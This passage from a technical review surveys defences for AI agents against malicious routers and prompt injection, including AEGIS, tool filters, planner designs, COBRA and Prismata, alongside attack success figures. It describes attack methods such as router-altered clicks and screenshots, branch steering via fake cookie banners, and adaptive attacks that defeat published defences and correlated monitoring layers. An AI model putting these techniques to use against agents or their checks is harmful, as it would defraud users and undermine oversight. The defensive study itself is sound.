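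The operator still handles accounts and billing outside the enclave but sees only encrypted content. In Xie and colleagues' tests, AEGIS blocked all the attacks in Liu and colleagues' classification, including those that copy secrets.

The delay is small. For short requests the median was 5.7 milliseconds, of which the enclave accounted for 2.0. Screenshots make requests larger, and the delay grew to 52 milliseconds at 1 MB and 183 at 4 MB. Even at 4 MB per step, a 20-step task would take less than four seconds longer, which is tolerable for an agent that already takes several seconds per click.

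AEGIS moves trust to the hardware and to the people who review the code. They have only 851 lines to review. In a trial with ten planted faults, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a full audit. The hardware has flaws too, and Xie and colleagues leave physical and side-channel attacks on the enclave out of scope. The operator can still observe the size and timing of messages, which AEGIS doesn't disguise, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such patterns.

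AEGIS's promise to change nothing also rules out some useful features. According to OpenRouter's *Router Metadata*, its service may shorten a long context, apply safety filters or call its own tools, and by default the reply shows none of this. AEGIS does none of these things inside the enclave. It also doesn't choose a model based on the content of a request, so a company that wants model routing would have to do it on the client's side or add code to the enclave, which would make the enclave harder to review.

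Connecting directly to the provider is the simplest remedy, but it gives up the router's conveniences, and the provider still sees everything. A company that runs its own router keeps most of the conveniences and avoids a dishonest operator, but it has to install updates quickly and protect the provider keys, as LiteLLM's troubles show.

### What about clicks?

None of these studies tested whether a router can hijack a computer-use agent by changing its clicks. Liu et al. and Fu et al. worked with coding agents, and Luo et al. used coding tasks and named tools. Xie et al. checked that their enclave carries images and tool calls unchanged but didn't attack an agent that operates a screen.

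The same weakness should still apply. A click reaches the application as a tool call containing two coordinates, and a router can change them without breaking the format. It would have to locate the target button, but it could use the screenshot to do so. Changing typed text is easier because the router wouldn't need to find anything on the screen. When the browser agent fills in the bank's form, for example, the router could replace the roofer's account number with another.

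One possible advantage of a computer-use agent is that the model receives a new screenshot after each action and might notice that something has gone wrong. That wouldn't help if the changed action was the final Confirm, or if the application ran several actions from one reply. The router could also alter the next screenshot to hide the result, much as ScreenSwap does. How often a model would notice in practice is unknown.

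Local checks are likely to be weaker for clicks than for shell commands. A list of permitted domains and packages doesn't help determine whether click(450, 320) is safe. The guardrail that compares clicks with reference buttons could catch a click that the router had redirected to a distinctive Delete button, but screenshots and explanations from the router would be as untrustworthy as those from a compromised runtime.

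A signature would suit clicks better, since it doesn't depend on whether an action looks dangerous. If the provider signed click(450, 320), any other coordinates would fail the check. To cover the whole exchange, the signed record would also have to include the screenshot, but Luo and colleagues define sign-c's canonical form to include only tool calls and the reason the reply ended. Extending it to images is probably not difficult, although a router that resizes screenshots to save money would then break the signature.

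## How far can the routing layer limit a hijacked agent?

Signed replies don't help if a line planted in the roofer's invoice has already fooled the model. Some defences therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. The basic reason, which Noyan gives in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

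### Offering only the tools a task needs

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, includes a simple defence called the tool filter. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task needs, and the agent can't call any others. An agent asked to summarise the user's mail gets a tool for reading mail but none for sending it, so a planted instruction to forward a message fails.

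*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) gives results for the benchmark's four areas:

| Area | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, tool filter | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 49.3% | 15.3% | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Slack | 74.3% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| Travel | 27.1% | 10.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
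| Workspace | 26.7% | 2.9% | 77.5% | 65.0% |

Across all 97 tasks, completion fell from about 82% to 70%. A newer comparison, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), found no such loss. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, against 67.1% without a defence. A classifier that looks for injections did about as well against attacks (7.9%) but cut completion to 42.1%. How much the filter reduces completion probably depends on how well the filtering model judges what a task needs.

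That judgement can be wrong in either direction. In tests for *Les Dissonances* (2025), the filter removed a web search tool when the user wanted stock prices, presumably because the model judged a search engine unnecessary. It also let through malicious tools whose descriptions presented them as necessary for the task, and the attacks then worked about as often as with no filter. The filter chooses tools before the agent opens any mail or web page, but it still reads text that tool developers wrote.

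Least privilege is the security rule that a program should have only the authority its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the rule applies at several levels. The tool filter limits only which tools an agent is offered. An operator can also control whether the agent may use a tool at the current step, which arguments it may pass, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

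*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) selects permissions instead of whole tools. The system arranges permissions in a hierarchy, in which full access to a mailbox includes permission to read it, and computes a minimal set that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the problem that there may be more than one such set. An agent could find the invoice with permission to read either the mailbox or a folder where the user saves attachments, and neither permission includes the other. MiniScope uses a cost model to choose, so the result depends on the costs somebody has assigned.

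Excess authority is common in practice. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published agent skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a particular job, and found that 6,590 (9.6%) could act beyond the user's task.

### When the needed tool is enough for the attack

Banking had the highest remaining attack success rate in the table. This fits a weakness of the tool filter, which can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires. To pay the roofer, an assistant needs one tool to read mail and another to make payments, so a perfect filter offers exactly those two. If a line planted in the invoice asks for a second payment to another account, the agent already has the tools to make it.

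Permission to use a tool is too coarse a limit on a hijacked agent. OAuth is the standard way for users to grant an app access to their accounts. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth permission covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not the payee or the amount. Many agent frameworks have the same gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools an agent gets, but by default they don't check whether each call is authorised given its actual arguments.

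PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, derives the permitted operations and their values from the user's request. In tests, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. This kind of check should stop the second payment, since the user asked for only one. It is unlikely to help if a fraudster has changed the account number on the bill itself, because the false number would still come from the source the user's request specifies.

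### Planning before reading the screen

A defence can fix more than the list of tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) caps a coding agent's authority before the model sees any text from the repository. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) fixes the agent's whole plan in advance.

The design divides the agent between two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program, which an ordinary interpreter runs, but it never sees the screen. The perception model looks at screenshots and page code and answers questions about them, but can't change the program.

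An earlier system, CaMeL, did this for agents with named tools, whose results are fairly predictable. A screen is harder to plan for, because the browser may be closed or a cookie banner may cover the page. The planner has to write a branch for every situation it can foresee, and each branch follows the same pattern:

1. The program asks the perception model to describe the screen or find a control.
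2. It checks the description against a predicted condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible.
3. The interpreter follows the matching branch and clicks or types.

The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning the agent performs only actions the planner wrote, in an order the planner allowed. A line in the invoice about forwarding the mailbox can't add a step, because the planner never reads it. The guarantee is weaker for clicks than for named tools. The plan may specify a click on the Confirm button, but the perception model supplies the coordinates. If an attacker gets it to return the wrong ones, the agent presses something else. The design also can't handle a request such as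 "do what my accountant's email asks", where the steps are in the untrusted text.

Foerster and colleagues say that their system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 15 steps, completed 109 automatically scored tasks alone. Under the planner, it completed 62 of these (57%) in five tries but only 31 (28%) in one. Five tries is generous, because somebody has to recognise which one worked, and a failed try on a live bank account may already have moved money.

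A small perception model loses less performance because the planner does most of the reasoning. UI-TARS alone completed 60 of 339 tasks. With the planner, it completed 51 in one try and 77 in three tries.

### Steering the agent down a valid branch

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack on their own design and call the attack branch steering. The attacker changes what the perception model reports so that the interpreter follows a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation.

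Nearly every plan for a browser includes a branch for closing cookie banners. In one attack, an advert imitates such a banner without containing any instruction to the agent. The perception model classifies it as a cookie banner, the interpreter follows the branch for closing it, and the click opens the attacker's website. A plan for paying invoices might include a branch that adds a late fee to overdue bills, which a fraudster could trigger by printing "overdue" on the bill.

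Foerster and colleagues tested two checks on the perception model. The first compared its answers with the page's code. It caught the fake banner in a simple image advert, which the code labelled as advertising, but failed when the advert format let the attacker change that label. The second used second opinions from independent models. These models couldn't separate fake banners from real ones without also rejecting many harmless pages, and an advert with specially altered pixels also got past them. The planner design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the second opinions raised this to 6.57 times.

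### Limits on every branch

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, published a defence called COBRA. It accepts that the perception model may be wrong and limits what each branch can do:

1. The planner writes a branching program, as before. It may use descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Still without seeing the screen, the planner attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send.
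3. While the program runs, the perception model has to return values in a declared format, such as a number for a price. The interpreter uses them to choose a branch, and the limits of any enclosing branches stay in force.
4. A proxy checks every web request and every call to an MCP tool against the current limits. When the agent leaves a branch, that branch's permissions end.

The third and fourth steps work together. If the active branch permits a request with a price of $40, the proxy blocks one with a price of $80. The proxy checks the request that a click produces, not the click itself.

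Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks and 199 attack cases, and COBRA blocked every attack. On the 74 cases that other agents could also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against the earlier planner design. COBRA wrongly blocked an action in 4 of 138 runs without an attack. The 97% "benign utility" in the paper's abstract is relative to the earlier planner design, which already performed much worse than an ordinary agent.

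The 0% attack success rate also partly reflects the scoring, which counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force and still got through. The result is therefore strong evidence that the proxies enforce the limits, but weaker evidence that the planner always writes limits that match what the user wants.

COBRA has a larger weakness on ordinary websites, where it needs an approved sitemap to tell one operation from another. The sitemap lists the site's operations and the requests they use, and few sites publish one. Without it, COBRA controls only which sites the agent contacts. When tested without sitemaps on WASP, a benchmark of web injections, COBRA blocked the five attacks that needed another site but none of the 14 that stayed on a permitted site. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, and the attack added an access key to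 a project on the same site. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 19. It could not block two further attacks because they changed only the wording of a permitted comment.

Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a crawler that drafts sitemaps. Its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 in another. A person still has to review them and keep them current.

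COBRA's effect on completed tasks depends on the models. The table shows results for 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, with up to five tries each:

| Models | Ordinary agent | With COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The gain in the first row comes from adding a much stronger model, so the other two rows better show how much the restrictions reduce task completion. Claude Sonnet 5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks with the restrictions. Its largest drop was in spreadsheets, from 35 tasks to 14, but it completed a few more in the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. Merging five draft plans into one raised first-try completion for GPT-5 with UI-TARS from 78 tasks to 105.

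Some harmful effects never reach the proxies in a form they can check. A shop's checkout request may contain only item numbers, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advert could show a fake one. A desktop program can send mail through SMTP or write directly to a file. A malicious tool server can also receive a normal call and do something harmful with it.

### Removing or locking parts of a page

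*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, July 2026) is a defence for browser agents that uses the page's own code, rather than a sitemap, to decide what the agent may see and click. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a product review contains an instruction aimed at the agent. Prismata can remove the review, or let the agent read it but not click anything in it. It can also disable buttons the task doesn't need, such as those for account settings.

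The difficulty is that a model has to read the page to make these decisions, and the attacker wrote some of the page. Prismata limits how much of it the model reads. A page's code is a tree, and every button has a path of enclosing elements from the root down to the button itself. Prismata uses the path in two ways:

- The action gate gives a model the user's task and one button's path, and asks whether the task needs that button. A malicious review elsewhere on the page isn't on the path, so it can't influence the answer.
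- Biba parsing, named after a 1977 model of data integrity, works down the path one element at a time. At each element, a model decides who wrote that part of the page before it sees what's inside. A heading such as "Customer Reviews" is enough to mark everything below it as untrusted. Lower elements can't regain trust.

The button gets the stricter of the two results:

cap(e, task) = min(cap_gate(e, task), cap_biba(e, task))

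Here, cap is what the agent may do with element e. A separate model, which reads only the user's request, decides whether the task needs reviews or adverts. Ordinary code then removes or locks the elements the task does not need and rejects any action on them.

An attacker can influence both decisions only by getting text onto a button's path with no earlier clue that it's untrusted. Villa and Tan sampled 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real pages. Of these, 1,086 (1.2%) had a button, link or other control beneath them, and 94 (0.1% of the total) also had no earlier clue. Most of the 94 were plain links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. Language models labelled the sample, so the figures contain some error. They also describe the average page, but an attacker can look for pages where the clues are missing.

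Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent. They used three kinds of pop-up attack and counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content. Prismata reduced average attack success from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task completion under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, it lowered task completion from 29.9% to 26.6%.

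Pop-ups are a fairly easy case because hardly any task needs them, so Prismata can remove them. Text the agent has to read, such as a review or the roofer's invoice, is harder to handle. Prismata also passed a test with WASP, but this adds little evidence because only one of the WASP attacks had worked on the undefended agent.

The labels were fairly accurate. Villa and Tan compared six models with a human expert on 20 harmless pages. The expert would have allowed at least 93% of the elements each model left available. A single mistake could still matter if it left the wrong button active.

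On a set of 20 tasks, the extra model calls raised the cost from $1.11 to $1.62, even with caching. These calls took longer in total than the agent's own calls, although some of them run in parallel.

### What do these defences trust, cost and leave open?

| Defence | What it has to trust | Effect on completed tasks | Attacks it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | The filtering model and the tool descriptions | From no loss to 12 percentage points on AgentDojo | Anything the permitted tools can do |
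| Plan written in advance | The planner and the interpreter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 28% of its completed tasks in one try, 57% in five | Branch steering and wrong coordinates |
| COBRA | The planner, the proxies, and approved site and tool descriptions | Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 51.0% to 38.8% | Other operations on a permitted site without a sitemap, free text, mail and files outside the web |
| Prismata | The labelling models and the structure of an honest website | GPT-5.4 mini fell from 29.9% to 26.6% | Attacks within the task's scope, and pictures |

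The performance losses were measured on different benchmarks and agents, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Prismata's seemingly small loss was measured on an agent that completed fewer than a third of its tasks even without the defence. A more capable agent might lose more, because longer tasks give the labels more chances to block a button the agent needs.

For a browser agent on ordinary websites, Prismata seems the easier of the newer systems to adopt, because the site's owner doesn't have to do anything. COBRA gives a firmer guarantee where an approved sitemap exists, because no labelling model has to read the attacker's text. Prismata could reduce what the agent reads while COBRA checks what it sends, but neither paper tests them together. The near-zero attack success rates also need to be confirmed against attackers who know the defence and keep trying.

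In the invoice example, Prismata would probably disable the Forward button, and a plan written in advance wouldn't include forwarding. A false account number on the bill would probably get past both, because paying the bill is the user's task.

### What if the tool is the whole screen?

Several of these checks depend on tools whose names identify what they do. A computer-use agent needs to click and type for almost every task, so a tool filter must either leave it with access to the whole screen or prevent it from working. A rule about arguments has little to check in `click(450, 320)`, which contains only screen coordinates. A rule against reading confidential data and then sending a message can't be applied if the log contains only clicks.

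The defences that still work get the missing meaning from other sources. The guardrail that compares clicks with reference buttons uses pixels, with the errors described earlier. COBRA uses the resulting web request, and Prismata uses the page's code. Prismata works on a text version of the page, so for an agent that reads screenshots, it would also have to mask the removed parts in the image. Villa and Tan leave this to future work.

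A desktop program may provide neither web requests nor page code, but the operator can still decide which files the agent's machine contains, which network addresses it can reach and which accounts are logged in. This applies Noyan's principle to agents that operate a screen. An agent that pays invoices could work in a virtual machine with one mailbox and one bank account with a low transfer limit. That wouldn't prevent the payment to the fraudster, but it would cap the loss without relying on any model's judgement. The agent router is well placed to enforce these limits, since it already decides which agent gets the task and which logins it can use.

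### When does asking the user help?

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) observes that agents now run sequences of tool calls without any one person approving each step. Requiring approval for every step would remove much of the reason for using an agent, and people who see constant prompts tend to approve them. In Liao and colleagues' tests, attacks on OpenAI's Operator were about four times as likely to succeed when the user approved everything.

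Asking the user a question is more useful before the agent has read anything untrusted. COBRA does this when the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has provided. Once the plan is fixed, nothing on a web page can trigger another question, so an attacker can't use one to trick or wear down the user. Foerster and colleagues suggest that users could also approve the plan. Few people would read 213 lines of code, but a short list of the sites, payees and amounts involved might be manageable.

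The other good moment to prompt the user is just before an action they can't undo. For a payment, the prompt should show the payee and amount from the outgoing request rather than rely on the model's explanation, because a deceived model may describe the payment as the roofer's.

Even a well-timed question helps only if the user has information the agent lacks. If COBRA prompts the user for the roofer's account number and the user copies it from the invoice, COBRA will treat the fraudster's account number as trusted for the rest of the task. To catch the fraud, the user has to compare the account number with an earlier bill or call the roofer on a phone number that isn't printed on the invoice.

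## How well do today's agents and defences hold against a determined attacker?

Restrictions on an agent matter most when an attacker can still fool its model. The newest models follow planted instructions much less often than models from a year ago did, but an attacker who keeps trying succeeds considerably more often than the headline rates indicate.

### What do developers report?

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it for safety. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports separate tests of agents that operate a computer and agents that use a browser.

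In the computer-use test, Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on models' responses, had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. In the browser test, professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Claude ran in Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser.

Anthropic ran both tests with and without safeguards. Its probes inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Each cell in the table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. All results are for models that reason at length before acting.

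| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 1.46%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.46%, 3 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

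The probes roughly halved the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 in the computer-use test, but the attacker still broke one scenario. Against Opus 4.8, the success rate per attempt also fell, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance. Halving the success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can make 200 attempts.

Auto mode's zero out of 129 is a much stronger result. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, though, the true rate could still be up to about 2% at the 95% confidence level. Cowork always runs the probes but doesn't always run auto mode, and Anthropic doesn't report browser results for the probes alone. It describes its attackers as refining their attacks against the model, not specifically against auto mode. In July, it was still setting up the bug bounty in which outsiders attack Opus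 5 directly.

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. The red-teamers broke 71 browser scenarios with Mythos 5 but only nine with the smaller Sonnet 5 when neither model had safeguards. A model router that sends risky browser steps to Mythos 5, the more capable model, would make a hijack more likely.

Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

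Most of this evidence is about Claude, largely because Anthropic publishes more. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what the large developers had disclosed by mid-2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, from a test that used known attacks and covered prompt injection only through connectors to outside services. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

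### How do different developers' models compare?

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark allows a comparison across developers. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports these rates for an attacker with 15 attempts:

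| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards. It tested the other models through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so the test conditions didn't favour Claude. But the attacks come from a fixed collection, and an attack that works on many models isn't necessarily the best one against Opus 5. None of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra.

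Gray Swan also runs a public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it says it funds itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the tracker's results for 15 injection attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of compromise, and the Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the chance of compromise for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Open models generally did worse than closed ones, so a developer who builds an agent on a cheap open model can't assume the rates in Anthropic's cards apply to that agent.

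### What happens when people attack in earnest?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes the public competition that led to the benchmark. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, in scenarios that covered named tools, coding and computer use. An attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

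Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are averages over all participants, including those who never found a working attack. A skilled attacker would do better than average, and others can copy a working attack once someone has found it.

Add-on defences have fared worse than the best models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

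A low attack success rate in a paper that introduces a defence may therefore show only that its authors didn't attack it very hard. They have little incentive to spend months breaking their own system, and a test with a fixed set of old attacks is much easier to pass. Anthropic cites this study as a reason to rely less on fixed sets. The near-zero rates for newer defences such as COBRA and Prismata also need testing against determined attackers before anyone relies on them. COBRA's enforcement doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so attackers would have to break it in a different way.

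Many defences have never been directly tested. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources published up to July 2026 and found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack. Researchers had directly tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them (42%), and strong protection was uncommon even in those cases.

### How much does repetition help?

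If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Measured results grow more slowly than the formula predicts, as the next table shows. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic.

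| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

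The gap probably exists mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 100 targets, with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every target has a 1% rate, the attacker compromises about 63 of them. If ten targets have a 10% rate and the other 90 are immune, the attacker almost certainly compromises all ten and none of the others.

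Opus 5's computer-use results are an extreme example. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread evenly at random, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios. In the one that was broken, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, while all 200 attempts at each of the other 13 failed, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe the risk in any scenario. With only 14 scenarios, it is also hard to estimate what share are this weak, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%.

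It matters whether a published attack success rate counts attempts or targets. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it reported that 1.4% of attempts succeeded against its browser extension with improved safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

The formula can also underestimate the risk if p comes from a clumsy first attempt, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. But failed attempts may alert the defender. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to break, and they risk detection if they keep trying.

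That argument is convincing for an attack on one company's agent. It is weaker for instructions on a public web page, which can reach every agent that visits, so the attacker doesn't need to keep trying or to succeed against a particular victim. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of following the instructions, the expected number of victims is 100. This holds even if the outcomes are strongly dependent, because the expected total is the sum of the individual probabilities.

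### Why can't the miss rates of two layers be multiplied?

Developers often combine several layers of defence in the hope that one catches what another misses. If the first layer misses a share m₁ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = m₁ · P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates is correct only if the second layer does as well on the attacks the first one missed as on attacks in general. Often it does worse, because those are the difficult ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses and m₂ is the second layer's own miss rate, the formula becomes

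P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% get past both (0.01 + 0.5 · 0.09). If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both and the second layer adds nothing.

Defence layers that share a model tend to have the same blind spots, as with the click router's difficulty score and risk flag. Layers also fail together when they share an input. For example, ScreenSwap's false screenshot reaches both the agent and its guardrail.

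Even separate models may not be enough, since a specially altered advert got past the independent second opinions in Foerster and colleagues' tests. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by searching for attacks that every layer misses, even if they are rare among ordinary attacks.

Anthropic says that the two layers of auto mode "fail independently", because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Using different inputs should reduce the number of attacks that both layers miss, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In the invoice example, a planted line about a second payment could look like a normal part of the bill, and the payment it causes would look like the one the user asked for. Both layers could miss the attack because it resembles the user's task. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the two layers miss the same attack. Its result of zero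 out of 129 measures the combination directly, so it is more useful than any estimate made by multiplying the layers' separate miss rates.

### What do separate measurements of each layer add?

An attack success rate doesn't show which layer of defence stopped the failed attacks. To find out, Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded all traffic between agents and their models. In each run, an outside agent sent the target a task through the Agent2Agent protocol and tried to get it to install a program that gave the attacker access to the machine. The attacker no longer needed the agent once the program was running, so the defences had to stop the attack before then.

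Han tested three versions of the attack on three agent programs, each with five models from Chinese developers, and ran every combination 20 times. An AI agent judged each of the 900 runs twice, and a person decided the cases where the two verdicts differed or the evidence was unclear.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
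| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

A conventional test would report only the 27.0%. In the full breakdown, 325 attacks got past the model, and the software stopped 82 of them, or about 25%. Han reports a 9.1% "interception rate" for the software because he divides by all 900 runs, most of which never reached it.

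The 25% figure may not hold for a system with a better model, because the attacks that fool that model may be harder or easier for the software to recognise. The only way to find out is to run them.

The three agent programs failed in different places. The middle column is the total of cases where the model stopped by itself or the software blocked the action.

| Agent program | Refused at the start | Stopped later | Attack succeeded |
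|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

The models refused less often at the start with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, but the attack succeeded only about half as often with OpenClaw because many more runs failed later. OpenClaw's developers would therefore gain most from helping the model recognise attacks earlier. A company that connects Claude Code to outside agents needs better controls on what the model can execute.

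All three programs ran the same five models, so the differences come from the software. Han traces much of Hermes' advantage to its label on incoming messages, which warns the model that the sender is untrusted. OpenClaw's label states only that the message arrived through the protocol. Claude Code has no built-in support for the protocol and added no label in the test. In further experiments, Han found that labelling untrusted content made the models markedly better at recognising attacks that arrived through messages, tools and memory.

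Han tuned the attack to produce a mix of outcomes, so 27% isn't an estimate of real-world risk. None of the runs used a Claude model. The attack wasn't designed to defeat the label, and an adaptive attacker might write text that explains the warning away. Labels are also harder to apply to screenshots. But Han's way of measuring would work for computer-use agents, and a system card that reported these four outcomes for computer use would be much more informative than one that reported a single rate.

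### Can prompt injection be eliminated?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Anthropic's result of zero with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI compares it to scams and social engineering, which people can reduce but not eliminate. Anthropic itself called injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5.

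The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more technical reason the same month, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so the NCSC warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. It advises developers to limit what a model can do after a successful injection, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

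Architectural defences, such as fixing the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, enforce the separation in the program around the model instead. Repeated attempts don't weaken this kind of guarantee. For example, a proxy that forbids payments to unlisted accounts blocks the ten-thousandth attempt as reliably as the first, provided the code is correct and the agent has no other way to pay.

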